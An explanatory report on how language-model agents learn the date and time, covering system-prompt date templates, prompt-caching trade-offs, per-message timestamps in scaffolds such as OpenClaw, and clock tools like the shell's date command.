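# How language-model agents see the time: clocks and timestamps in deployed scaffolds

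## Why does a language model have to be told the time?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent combines such a model with ordinary software that lets it take actions such as running commands, changing files and fetching web pages. This software, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness, assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests and passes back the results. All the text the model receives when it produces its next output is its context, which usually starts with a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions.

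An agent that is wrong about the time can do damage, because some agents work for hours on one task and people come back to old conversations after weeks. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who books a medical check-up for May 6, returns to the same conversation on June 5 and asks how to plan her evening. An assistant that treats the check-up as upcoming will advise her to fast for it.

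The computer that runs the scaffold has a clock, but a language model has "no internal clock and can only infer time from context" (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026, *AgentTime*).

### One turn, step by step

A language model has to be told the time because of how an agent runs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example that starts with a user typing "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

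The scaffold first assembles the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a message about the agent's permissions, a message about the local environment, and finally the user's request. The environment message shown in the article contains only the current folder and the name of the shell (the program that runs typed commands), so it doesn't give the model the time.

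The model then writes tokens, which form either an answer for the user or a tool call, a written request that the scaffold executes. Here the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. No outside information can reach the model while it is writing.

Next the scaffold runs the command, which may take two seconds or ten minutes. The model does no work on the task in the meantime. The scaffold can measure how long the command takes. For example, the shell tool in Codex accepts a timeout in milliseconds, and enforcing it requires tracking the time. But the elapsed time reaches the model only if the scaffold or the command writes it into the result.

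The scaffold appends the result, three failed tests, to the context and calls the model again with the whole text. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so prompt caching makes the repeated calls cheaper. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, its Copilot command-line agent also sends the model the full conversation history on every call. In the auth.ts example, the model then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and writes its answer after they pass. Anthropic counts four turns here, one for each call to the model. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, as does the rest of this report.

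The model itself keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build their own scaffolds, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history every time. Each message in its examples has two fields, role (user or assistant) and content. The reply includes an identifier, the model's name, a reason for stopping and a token count, but no time. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation. A stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, so the server must be running a clock, but that clock is outside the model.

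### Why a second and a month look the same

Suppose the user reads the answer and types "Now do the same for login.ts", either one second later or one month later. In both cases the scaffold appends her message to the same history and calls the model. Unless something adds the time to the context, the two contexts match token for token, and no model, however capable, can tell them apart.

Su and colleagues built an experiment on this. In their "Natural" condition, the stored booking, the notes and the follow-up question are byte-identical whether the user returns one day before the event, 30 days after it or 120 days after it. The agent can find out which of the three dates it is only by calling a clock tool. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) coined the term "temporal blindness" for agents' failure to account for real time that passes between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally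 Blind*, they made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, with a short, a medium and a long gap before the user's last question. The versions differ only in the timestamps after the gap, so without timestamps they are identical.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the length of the text can stand in for a clock. It divides a model's existence into an active state, in which the model processes input and generates output, and a standby state, in which it computes nothing and waits. When new input ends the standby, the model has access to the number of tokens that arrived but not to how long the user took to send them. The token count is a poor guide to that time, because a user may spend ten minutes on a six-word message or paste in a page within a second.

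For the model's own output the idea has more going for it. If a model generates text at a steady speed, then

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token,

and the tokens, at least, are in the context. The speed isn't. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives figures for 200 tokens of code: 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-centre chip), 8 seconds through a remote service with network delay, 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed model. That is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds per token for the same text, and it helps to explain why models estimate their own speed badly. Nor does the formula cover the waiting, which in agent work can be most of the time: a slow test suite may print only one line.

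Time reaches language models as text, with one exception. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a research prototype that feeds elapsed time to a language model as a number outside the visible prompt. The experiment does not include the full agent loop. This model still has to be told the time, because the number has to come from a clock elsewhere in the system.

### Clocks and ways of writing the time

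Wall-clock time is the date and time of day in the world, such as 7:30 a.m. on April 4, 2020. A timestamp is a written record of the wall-clock time of an event. Cheng and colleagues put timestamps such as `[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z]` in front of messages. Elapsed time is the interval between two events. If a second message is stamped 10:25:14 on the same day, the elapsed time is two and a half minutes.

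Time zones are defined by their offsets from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the date can differ between them as well as the hour. At 07:30:59 UTC on April 4, 2020, it was 09:30:59 in Berlin and 21:30:59 on April 3 in Honolulu. An agent that is given "today's date" without a time zone can therefore be off by a day.

Timestamps like the one above follow the international standard ISO 8601. They run from the largest unit to the smallest, year to second, with a T between the date and the time. A final Z means UTC, and `+02:00` means two hours ahead of UTC. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne, 2002) defined the internet's version of the format.

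Unix time is the number of seconds since 00:00 UTC on January 1, 1970, excluding leap seconds, which timekeepers have occasionally added to UTC to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. People can't read a Unix time at sight, but software can easily convert it. The Open Group's *gmtime, gmtime_r* (2024) specifies the standard function for converting it to a calendar date in UTC.

All of these express wall-clock time, but an administrator can set a computer's wall clock forward or back. If that happens in the middle of a job, subtracting the start time from the end time gives the wrong duration. Operating systems therefore also provide a monotonic clock, which only counts forward from an arbitrary start. On Linux it starts when the machine boots. The GNU C Library's *Getting the Time* explains that this clock can measure elapsed time but not absolute time.

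Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)* manual page shows readings from several clocks at one moment. The table gives two of them, with the calendar forms calculated from the Unix time.

| Form | Reading at the same moment |
|---|---|
| Unix time | 1585985459 |
| ISO 8601, in UTC | 2020-04-04T07:30:59Z |
| ISO 8601, in Berlin | 2020-04-04T09:30:59+02:00 |
| ISO 8601, in Honolulu | 2020-04-03T21:30:59-10:00 |
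| Monotonic clock | 52395.722 (14 h 33 min 15 s) |

The last row shows Linux's monotonic clock, which doesn't give the date. It counts the time since the machine booted, but stops while the machine is suspended. A related clock in the same printout includes suspended time and reads 20 hours and 11 minutes, so this machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours. An agent that used the monotonic clock to time an overnight job on a closed laptop would miss the time the laptop was suspended.

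A monotonic clock is the right instrument for measuring elapsed time on a machine that stays awake. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use one to measure how long agents work. They run it outside the container, the sealed environment in which the agent's commands execute, so the agent can look up the time but can't see or alter the runtime that the experimenters record.

### Date, hour, duration and order

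"Knowing the time" covers at least four things: the date, the time of day, how long something took, and which of two events came first. An agent can have the last of these without any of the others. Here is a log of the auth.ts job, cut down to its essentials:

```
npm test        3 failed
edit auth.ts    saved
npm test        3 passed
```

The tests failed before the edit and passed after it, which is enough to tell whether the edit worked. But the log would look the same whatever the year or time of day, and whether minutes or days passed between the second line and the third.

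A language model needs little help to tell the order of events, because its context is a sequence. Wang and colleagues point out that tokens follow one another just as events do. But Claude Code can run several read-only tools at once, so their results may not appear in the context in the order in which they finished. Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter list of items, which may lose details of what happened when.

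The other kinds of knowledge each need their own text. If the last line of the log ended with "in 2.4 s", the agent would know one duration but not the date. If two lines started with "09:14" and "09:20", it would know the time of day, but the interval between them could be six minutes or a day and six minutes. A full ISO 8601 stamp on every line would give all of this for the events in the log, but it would not give the current time, because the agent may be reading the last line a month after it was written.

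Training doesn't give a model the current time either. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. The present must be later than the cutoff, but the data can't show how much later.

### Supplied, requested and inferred time

An agent can learn the time in three ways: the scaffold can put it in the context unasked, the agent can request it with a tool call, or the agent can infer it from traces that software left for other purposes.

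Open WebUI's *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)* describes the first two routes in one product, an interface for chatting with language models. By default, the software puts the date, weekday and time to the minute into the system prompt. It also offers a tool, `get_current_timestamp`, that returns the current Unix time and an ISO date, but the model gets these only if it calls the tool.

When the scaffold supplies the time, the agent doesn't have to ask for it, but the timestamp starts going out of date as soon as it is written. An agent that requests the time gets a current reading, but something in the context has to make the time look relevant before it will ask. Su and colleagues compare the two by putting the current date in the user's request in one condition and requiring the agent to call a clock in another. They also test a mixture, in which the scaffold inserts a completed clock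 call and its result before the model writes anything, so the context looks as if the model had made the call itself.

An agent that isn't told the time has to infer it from whatever its context happens to contain. A time cue is anything in the context from which the time or an interval can be inferred, such as the number of seconds a test took, the date a file was last changed, or the date on a web server's response. Some cues are very indirect. Garikaparthi mentions step counts, token counts and timeouts, and regards them, along with timestamps in prompts, as makeshift substitutes for a continuous sense of time. Agents rely on such cues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time information from records of finished runs, agents' estimates of how long the runs had taken got worse.

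The next sections cover supplied, requested and inferred time, in that order. Later sections cover how agents use the time.

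## How does the date get into the system prompt, and when is it out of date?

A scaffold can supply the date with a template, a fixed text with gaps to fill in, such as `Today's date: {{TODAYS_DATE}}`. When a session starts, the scaffold reads a computer's clock, converts the reading to a calendar date, puts the date in the gap and sends the text to the model as part of the system prompt. After that, the date is ordinary text and doesn't change as the clock advances.

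The date in the system prompt depends on whose clock the scaffold reads (the user's machine or a company's server), which time zone it uses, how much of the reading it keeps, and whether it ever updates the date after inserting it.

Anthropic publishes some of its templates, but for other products, much of the evidence comes from people who record what the software sends. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) describes running Claude Code with the message "hello" and saving the request it sent to Anthropic's servers. He couldn't copy the complete prompt from the program file because Claude Code fills in parts of it only when it runs. Each capture shows what one version of a program sent on one day.

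### What the products supply

Anthropic's apps for its Claude models (the website and the desktop and phone apps) used to give the date near the start of the system prompt. In Anthropic's *System prompts*, the second sentence of the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, is "The current date is {{currentDateTime}}". The 2026 templates give the date near the end. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) has it in the closing passage on the training cutoff for both Sonnet 4.6 (February) and Opus 4.7 (April). The November 9 template for Opus 5, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has it in the same place, about 26,000 characters in. The sentence instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would "if talking to someone from {{currentDateTime}}". The model can work out from this how much time it has missed, which on November 9 was a little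 over five months.

The placeholder's name suggests both a date and a time, but the apps may fill in only the date. In *System Prompt*, the GitHub user alespignaNT (2026) posted a copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt with the placeholder filled in: "The current date is Friday, February 06, 2026." This is one unofficial copy, and its wording differs from that of the later templates, so it doesn't establish whether the apps now include the time.

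Anthropic's overview page for these prompts long used the current date as its example of the information they supply. A later version, *System prompts*, uses the company's current models and products instead. The November template for Opus 5 still contains the date placeholder, so the new example doesn't mean that Anthropic dropped the date. According to the overview, the published text is only one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't apply to the API, so developers who call the model from their own software have to supply the date themselves.

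OpenAI, by contrast, added the date to the model's context in its API, at least for GPT-5 in August 2025. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent the model only the words "current date" and got back "2025-08-15". He then added his own system prompt asking for French, and got the same date in French. The model has no clock, so it must have read the date in its context. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to reveal what appears to be the hidden text, which begins "Current date: 2025-08-15". Willison couldn't confirm the rest of it but thought it was probably accurate. The date line gives no time zone, so it can be a day off for some users.

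A Codex agent may still get the date, even though the Codex environment message that Bolin showed doesn't include one. A provider can add the date on the server, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and the addition won't appear in the scaffold's own code.

*Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces Claude Code's whole prompt as of December 9, 2025. Near the end, an environment block lists the working directory, the operating system and `Today's date:`, followed by a placeholder. The prompt also includes the state of the project's version history, with the warning that it is "a snapshot in time, and will not update during the conversation". The date is also a snapshot but has no such warning. According to Anthropic's newer documentation on caching, the working directory, platform, shell and operating system version appear in an announcement at the start of the conversation, outside the system prompt.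 That list doesn't include the date, so it is unclear from the documentation where Claude Code puts it now.

Open WebUI's default prompt gives the time to the minute. Users can also put the date and time in their own prompts with placeholders such as `{{CURRENT_DATE}}`, so they can choose where the date goes and whether to include a clock time.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that was still called Clawdbot in January 2026, used to supply the time to the minute. The table includes its prompt from before and after it stopped doing so.

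| Product | What the system prompt or opening message contains | Resolution | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps, Opus 4.6 | `The current date is Friday, February 06, 2026.` | Day | February 2026, unofficial copy |
| Claude's apps, Opus 5 | `someone from {{currentDateTime}}` | Not shown in the template | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | `Today's date:` and a date | Day | December 2025 |
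| GPT-5 through the OpenAI API | `Current date: 2025-08-15` | Day | August 2025 |
| Codex | Folder and shell | No date | 2026 |
| Open WebUI | Date (YYYY-MM-DD), time (HH:MM), weekday | Minute | January 2026 |
| OpenClaw, before the change | `Thursday, January 15th, 2026 — 3:07 PM (America/Chicago)` | Minute | January 2026 |
| OpenClaw, after the change | `Time zone: America/Chicago` | Time zone only | January 2026 |

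A scaffold can read the minute as easily as the date. The main reason to leave the minute out is prompt caching.

### Why a clock defeats prompt caching

Before a model writes anything, it has to process every token of the context, and an agent sends nearly the same context on every call. Prompt caching saves most of the repeated work. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends a request with the system prompt at the start, then the project's instructions, then the conversation so far and the new message.
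2. The server processes the request and keeps the results of the computation.
3. When the next request arrives, the server compares it with the earlier one from the first token onward.
4. For as long as the two match exactly, the server reuses the stored results and charges a lower rate.
5. From the first difference onward, it processes everything again, including passages that haven't changed.

A language model's results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one token can alter the results for every later token, but not for earlier ones. Claude Code therefore puts the text that changes least at the start.

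The results stored on the server expire after five minutes or an hour, depending on the setting, and each reuse restarts the countdown.

Suppose the first line of the system prompt is `Current time: 23:50`. A call one minute later has `23:51` there instead. The match ends a few tokens into the prompt, so the server has to process the rest again, even though only one digit is different.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), so processing a 20,000-token system prompt in full costs 16 cents. If we assume for this example that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, reading the same prompt from the cache costs 1.6 cents.

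If the agent makes at least one call a minute for an hour, a clock that shows minutes produces 60 different prompts. The server would have had to process the first one in full anyway. The clock is responsible for the other 59:

extra cost per hour = 59 × ($0.16 − $0.016) ≈ $8.50.

The number of calls doesn't affect this figure, because every call after the first in each minute can use the cache. The next table compares one call a minute with six.

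| Calls in an hour | Prompt with the time to the minute | Same prompt without a clock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $9.60 | $1.10 | $8.50 |
| 360 | $14.40 | $5.90 | $8.50 |

The assumed discount matters little, since the difference would be only $9.44 even if cached tokens were free. The figures leave out the charge for storing new results, which would make the clock somewhat more expensive.

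They also leave out the conversation, which is a bigger omission. The conversation comes after the clock, and in a long session it may be several times the length of the system prompt. With 100,000 tokens of conversation after the same prompt, the clock would cost about $51 an hour. The agent would also respond more slowly, because processing 120,000 tokens takes longer than fetching stored results.

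A date changes only once a day, at midnight. With the same prompt and conversation, that change causes one extra pass, which costs about 86 cents. Including the date but not the time is therefore a good compromise for an agent that makes calls day and night. The case for leaving out the time is weaker in a slow chat. If a user replies every ten minutes and the cache lasts for five, the server has already discarded its results when the next message arrives, so a clock in the prompt costs nothing extra.

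The position of the date also affects caching. Anthropic notes that separate requests from one organisation can share cached results if they use the same model and start with the same text. When the date changes, a date in the second sentence, as in the Haiku 4.5 prompt, leaves almost no shared text, while a date 26,000 characters in leaves everything before it reusable. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the only date placeholder in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 comes a few lines from the end, which he thought made sense for caching. The template in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) confirms the position, but the caching explanation is Willison's inference.

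Putting the date late can't protect anything that comes after it, which includes the whole conversation and possibly more of the system prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that wasn't in the published prompt, the model replied that the published prompt is followed by further blocks of instructions on memory, web search and other features. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't publish every version.

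### OpenClaw takes the clock out

OpenClaw's developers did more than make the date less precise or move it later in the prompt. The old prompt had a section headed "Current Date & Time" that gave the weekday, the date, the time to the minute, the time zone and the user's preference for a 12-hour or 24-hour clock. This section came before the user's own files, so whenever the minute changed, the server had to process those files and the conversation again.

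A *perf* change listed under Clawdbot version 2026.1.23 reduced the section to one line, such as `Time zone: America/Chicago`. The heading stayed the same, although the section no longer contained a date or time. The developers moved the time to `session_status`, a tool that displays a card of session details. The agent can still get the time to the minute, but it has to call the tool, and the result goes at the end of the context, where it doesn't invalidate the cache.

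The change removed another useful sentence. When the old software knew the user's time zone but not the time, it wrote "Current time unknown; assume UTC for date/time references." Assuming UTC was poor advice, but the agent could at least learn from the sentence that the time was missing, which it can't from the new section. The description of `session_status` wasn't much help either. It recommended the tool for questions about model use, and the developers only added the word "time" to the list of what the card shows. An agent had to notice that word and connect it with a question about, say, next Tuesday.

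Some agents gave the wrong day of the week, and the project's developers responded with a one-line hint in the system prompt to use `session_status` for the current date. They kept the date out of the prompt and wrote an automatic test that fails if anyone puts it back. The hint never changes, so it adds almost no cost once the prompt is cached, but the agent now has to request a date it used to be given. The developers' preferred long-term fix was to timestamp each incoming message.

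### A session that starts at 23:50

A developer starts a session with a coding agent at 23:50 on Tuesday, October 6, 2026. The scaffold writes `Today's date: 2026-10-06` into the system prompt, which is correct. At 00:10 she asks the agent to add a release note with today's date, check the log for today's errors and schedule the release for tomorrow.

An agent that relies on its prompt dates the note October 6. It searches the log for October 6 and misses everything from the last ten minutes. It schedules the release for October 7, which is already today. None of these mistakes produces an error message, and people may not discover the wrong date on the note until weeks later.

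If sessions start at random times of day, the chance that one runs past midnight is its length divided by 24 hours. That is less than 1% for a ten-minute session and one in three for an eight-hour session. A date in the prompt therefore rarely went out of date during short chats, but it will do so more often as agents work for longer.

A clock time in the prompt would have been out of date within a minute, but it could have helped here. An agent that reads "23:50" and then sees a long series of tool calls has reason to suspect that midnight has passed. With only "October 6", it can't tell whether the session started in the morning or just before midnight. Wording the line as "This session started at 23:50 on October 6" could also help, because it stays true after midnight, when a line labelled "Today's date" becomes false. The scaffold would never need to update the line, so it wouldn't break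 the cache during the session.

At midnight the scaffold has three options. It can do nothing, and the agent then works with yesterday's date unless it checks a clock.

The scaffold can rewrite the date in the system prompt. The model must then reprocess everything after the date, which is acceptable once a day. But on some models, changing the date can now make a request fail. Scaffolds send back the model's recorded reasoning, in units called thinking blocks, along with the rest of the history. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers check that nothing before such a block has changed. For accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, a request gets an error if it includes an old block and the system prompt has changed. A beta option lets the scaffold have the blocks dropped instead.

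The scaffold can also leave the system prompt alone and append a message with the new date to the conversation. This adds only a few tokens and keeps the cache intact. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already adds a message to the conversation when a user switches to a different output style or a file changes. The documentation doesn't mention a similar message when the date changes at midnight. A scaffold that adds one leaves two dates in the context, and the agent has to use the later one.

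### Resumed and summarized sessions

The error can grow from one day to weeks if the developer closes the session and resumes it in November. Anthropic explains that, by default, a resumed conversation in Claude Code keeps its original system prompt, even if she has since installed a new version of the program. Keeping the same prompt before the conversation history is meant to let any results still in the cache be reused. After a month the cache will have expired, but the old prompt stays. If that prompt includes a date, as it did in the capture of December 2025, it will still give the date as October 6 when the agent resumes work in November.

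When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it by replacing the history with a summary. The first time it compacts a resumed conversation, it also switches to the current system prompt. The date can therefore become correct partway through a long resumed session, though nothing in the work explains the change.

Compaction may make matters worse for a session that has run without a break since 23:50. Claude Code keeps the existing system prompt in that case, so a date in it would still be October 6. If the scaffold had appended a message with the new date at midnight, that message would survive only if the summary included it. Relative dates are also a risk. If the user says at 23:55 that she wants the release "tomorrow", and the summary leaves out the date on which she said it, the agent can't tell which day she meant.

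Agents working on the same job can also have different dates in their system prompts. In Claude Code, a subagent, which is a helper that the main agent starts for part of the work, has its own system prompt. If the scaffold fills in the date when it writes that prompt, a subagent that starts at 00:10 gets October 7 while the main agent still has October 6. If the main agent then tells the subagent to "check today's log", the subagent could open the log for October 7 instead of October 6. A fork, which is a copy of the main agent, inherits its system prompt exactly, so it would also have October 6.

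## Which messages reach the model with a timestamp?

A scaffold that keeps the time out of the system prompt, for example to allow caching, can put it in the messages instead. It has to write the time into the message text because the message formats of the main model APIs have no timestamp field.

### What the APIs send and return

Anthropic's messages have only a role and content. Its tool results have no field for the time either, only the content and the identifier of the call they answer, according to *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main API. In the page's example, a user asks what the S&P 500 is at "today", and a stock-price tool returns `259.75 USD` with no date. If the user comes back the next morning, nothing in the result shows that the price is a day old.

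In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, an input message can have a role, content, a type and a phase, which marks an assistant message as commentary or as the final answer, but it has no field for its creation time. The response includes a Unix timestamp called `created_at`, but this goes to the developer's software. When the software sends the answer back as part of the history, the model won't see the time unless the software copies it into the content.

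With most commercial models, outsiders can't see how a request becomes the tokens the model reads. A comment in Anthropic's developer kit says only that the API "transforms requests into a format suitable for the model". OpenAI has published the format for its freely downloadable gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's guide, each message becomes a header followed by its content. In OpenAI's code, a header can hold the author, recipient, channel and content type. A gpt-oss model can therefore read a message's timestamp only if someone wrote it into the content.

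The gpt-oss system message has a line for the date, labelled `Current date:`. In the guide's sample code, the developer sets this date with a function called `with_conversation_start_date`. The function's name is more accurate than the label, because the line doesn't change if the conversation continues past midnight.

### Times the model never sees

Software often stores a timestamp with every message but doesn't send the timestamp to the model. An example from Pydantic shows that Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, keeps a timestamp beside the text of each user prompt. In open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.session.message*, each stored message has a `created_at` field, and the software converts messages to the model provider's format before sending them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats have no such field.

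Claude's session files also contain timestamps, but Anthropic's developer kit dropped them, so even developers reading the files through the kit did not get them. In October 2025, danielsiwiec (2025) proposed a change to include them.

A chat app can likewise show "Yesterday, 16:05" beside a message by reading the time from its database. If the user then writes "use the figure I sent yesterday afternoon", she is referring to a timestamp on her screen that the model may not have.

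Conversely, Deep Agents' *Reminders* describes text, such as the current date, that the software adds to a user's message for the model but hides from the user. Pydantic's *system reminders* reach the model in one request but, by default, not in the next, although they stay in the stored history. So neither the user's screen nor the stored history reliably shows what the model could read at a given step. To find out, a developer has to inspect the request itself, as Zechner did with Claude Code.

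### How scaffolds add the time

The simplest method is a prefix on each user message. ClawSeed's *Prompt Cache Optimization* describes an agent program whose developers moved the time out of the system prompt and into messages like this one:

```
[2024-06-14 15:42:00 CST] What is the weather today?
```

The prefix adds about 30 bytes per message. Its abbreviation is ambiguous, because CST can mean Central Standard Time in North America or China Standard Time, which are 14 hours apart. This example is dated June, when Chicago is on daylight time, so CST probably means China Standard Time here, but a model would have to infer that. An offset such as `+08:00` would be clearer.

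OpenClaw's developers had wanted to stamp incoming messages when they took the clock out of the system prompt. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Timezones*, the stamps gave the time to the minute. They could also include the time elapsed since an earlier message, and users could switch either part off. The version in OpenClaw's *Date and time*, from November, adds the weekday and the seconds, and describes both parts as built in:

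```
[WhatsApp +1555 +30s Sun 2026-01-18 00:20:12 CST] follow-up
```

The `+30s` is the elapsed time, which the scaffold calculates so the model doesn't have to. OpenClaw now also supplies the date and time zone with every turn, outside the system prompt, which makes up for much of what the January change removed.

A timestamp at the start of each user message is current only when the turn begins. If the agent then makes tool calls for 40 minutes, the newest timestamp in its context is 40 minutes old. ClawSeed's developers suggest running a clock command when a task needs an exact time. A scaffold could also write the time at the top of every tool result, which would give the agent the current time at each step without running a command.

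The operator can also supply the time in a separate note. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how developers can insert system messages partway through a conversation, and its suggested uses include a "freshness note" and a session deadline. Such a note has more authority than a prefix in the user's text, which a user could imitate by typing a date in brackets. However, Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may disregard a note that directly follows a tool result, because it trained them to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results.

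Developers can set these notes to disappear from the model's view when the next user message or tool result arrives. This keeps old readings from piling up, but it also removes the earlier times needed to measure an interval. For example, the latest note may show 15:40 when the note showing that the job started at 14:55 is gone. The scaffold also can't update an old note. It has to resend the original text, and on recent Claude models a changed timestamp invalidates the reasoning recorded after it.

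*TIME* (2026) describes a training method in which user messages can start with a date and time in a `<time>` tag. Some user turns, called tick events, contain only the tag and represent time passing in silence.

### The same exchange with and without stamps

Suppose the stock-price tool returns its result shortly before the New York market closes on a Monday, and the user writes again on Tuesday morning. The table shows both messages in three forms.

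| Form | Tool result | User's next message |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | `259.75 USD` | `Put the current price in my report.` |
| Absolute stamps | `[Mon 2026-10-05 15:59:30 -04:00] 259.75 USD` | `[Tue 2026-10-06 09:45:30 -04:00] Put the current price in my report.` |
| Elapsed time | `259.75 USD` | `[+17h 46m] Put the current price in my report.` |

Without stamps, the agent knows only that the price came before the request. It may well copy the old price into the report.

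With absolute timestamps, the model can subtract one from the other to find that the price is almost 18 hours old. It can also date the report and work out that the market closed at 16:00 and reopened at 9:30, so the price has probably moved.

With elapsed time, the agent gets the age of the price without any arithmetic, but it can't tell whether the market has been open since, or what date to write. If it knew the date and time of the first message, it could add up the intervals, but only while all of them stay in the context. If a summary drops one, the agent can no longer calculate the current date and time, whereas an absolute timestamp stays correct even when the messages around it are gone. The starting point of the interval also has to be clear, because "+17h 46m" could run from the tool result, the agent's last answer or the user's last message, and after a long turn these can be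 hours apart. OpenClaw's combination of the two forms avoids most of these problems.

### Messages that bring their own times

Many messages that an agent handles come from other systems, which have usually dated them. An email has a Date header, which the sender's software writes, and the mail servers along the way add more times. A calendar entry has a start time and often records when someone created or last changed it. Comments on a software issue have dates, though a copied page may show only the day, or a phrase like "3 days ago" that soon becomes out of date.

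Chat services format timestamps differently. Discord supplies ISO times in UTC, Slack supplies strings that resemble Unix time, and Telegram and WhatsApp each use their own format. When an agent fetches messages from these services, OpenClaw keeps the original value and adds the same time in two standard forms, Unix time in milliseconds and ISO 8601 in UTC. OpenClaw doesn't do this for chat exports that people paste in, which often give local times without a time zone.

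Stored memories need dates for the same reason. A note that reads "The user is moving house next month" is useless or misleading if the agent can't tell when it was saved. *ChronoState* cites earlier work on generative agents, simulated characters that used time-stamped experiences to behave consistently over several simulated days.

### Messages between agents

Agents that work for different companies can exchange messages through A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. The protocol has a standard place for the time, but it is outside the message. The fields in Google Cloud's *Message* are identifiers, a role, the content, free-form metadata and a list of extensions. A sender can put a time in the metadata, but the receiving agent's software has to be written to look for it there.

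The A2A protocol's timestamp belongs to the status of a task, such as "working" or "completed". Google Cloud's *TaskStatus* defines it as the time when the status was recorded. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 added milliseconds to it. Google Cloud's *Task* describes a task as having one current status and a history of messages. An agent that takes over a task with 20 messages in its history may therefore get the time of the latest status but no times for the messages.

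An identifier can reveal a time by accident. A sample request from Corti, which offers agents through A2A, contains a message ID, a role and a question about a medical code. The ID is a version 7 UUID, which starts with its creation time in milliseconds. This one decodes to 01:27 UTC on November 4, 2024, before A2A existed, so it is presumably made up. A real ID would show when the message was created, but the agent could use it only if the scaffold put the ID in the context and the agent thought to decode it.

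### When it happened, when it was sent, when the agent read it

Even a correct timestamp can mislead an agent that mistakes it for the time of a different event. Suppose a website goes down at 02:10. At 02:25 a monitoring program sends an email saying "The site has been down for 15 minutes." An agent that checks the inbox on a schedule reads the email at 08:00.

The outage started at 02:10, the email was sent at 02:25, and the agent read it at 08:00. The agent can use the Date header and the text to work out when the outage started. It also needs the current time, which no email can contain, to work out that the site may have been down for almost six hours. If it has only the email, it may report a 15-minute outage.

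The scaffold could supply the current time in the text that starts the scheduled job, but that text may give the time the job was due instead of the time it ran. For example, if a laptop is asleep at 08:00, a job due then may start at 09:10 with text that still says "daily 08:00 check".

Some timestamp fields are ambiguous about which moment they record. The optional time in Google Cloud's *google.cloud.ces v1.types.Message*, part of a different agent platform, is when the message "was sent or received". These times are nearly the same in a live chat, but can be eight hours apart for a message from a phone that was offline overnight. In the conversations that Cheng and colleagues built, each timestamp records when the message was complete. An older version of Pydantic's documentation describes a field in Pydantic AI for when a tool returned. If a tool reads a price at 09:00 and returns it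 at 09:10, a timestamp taken on return makes the price look ten minutes newer than it is.

### How common are per-message stamps?

OpenClaw and ClawSeed timestamp each message, according to their documentation. Developers who build on Anthropic's or OpenAI's API have to add timestamps themselves. There seems to be no public count of the products that timestamp each message.

The documentation for the large chat apps mostly doesn't cover message timestamps. Anthropic has described giving Claude the date "at the start of every conversation" in its apps, but doesn't mention times on later messages. Open WebUI's page on dates and times doesn't mention message timestamps. Some users evidently want more than their apps provide. The add-on directory Drio lists temporal-mcp, which gives an agent one tool for the time elapsed between turns and another for detecting that the day has changed, though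 the agent has to call them to get this information.

A product may send timestamps even if its documentation doesn't mention them, as the hidden date in GPT-5's context showed. A user can test for them by returning to a chat after a day and asking, with tools switched off, when she sent her first message. If the model gives the right time to the minute, it almost certainly read it in its context. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that there was no timestamp, since the model may have had one and failed to use it.

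## How does an agent read a clock in the middle of a task?

During a long turn, an agent usually has to make a tool call to get the current time. The time comes from the computer that runs the command or tool, which may not be in the user's time zone.

### Commands and code

An agent with a shell can run `date`. On a Linux machine set to Berlin time, the result might be:

```
Tue Oct  6 16:29:45 CEST 2026
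```

On most Linux systems, `date` can also print Unix time (`date +%s`) or fractions of a second. The PowerShell equivalent is `Get-Date`.

A developer's laptop normally runs on local time, but containers and cloud machines usually run on UTC, where the same command would print 14:29:45. `date` labels the time zone, but Python's `datetime.now()` returns the machine's local time to the microsecond without a label, so an agent in a cloud container can give a user in Berlin a time that is two hours off. `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` avoids this by adding `+00:00`.

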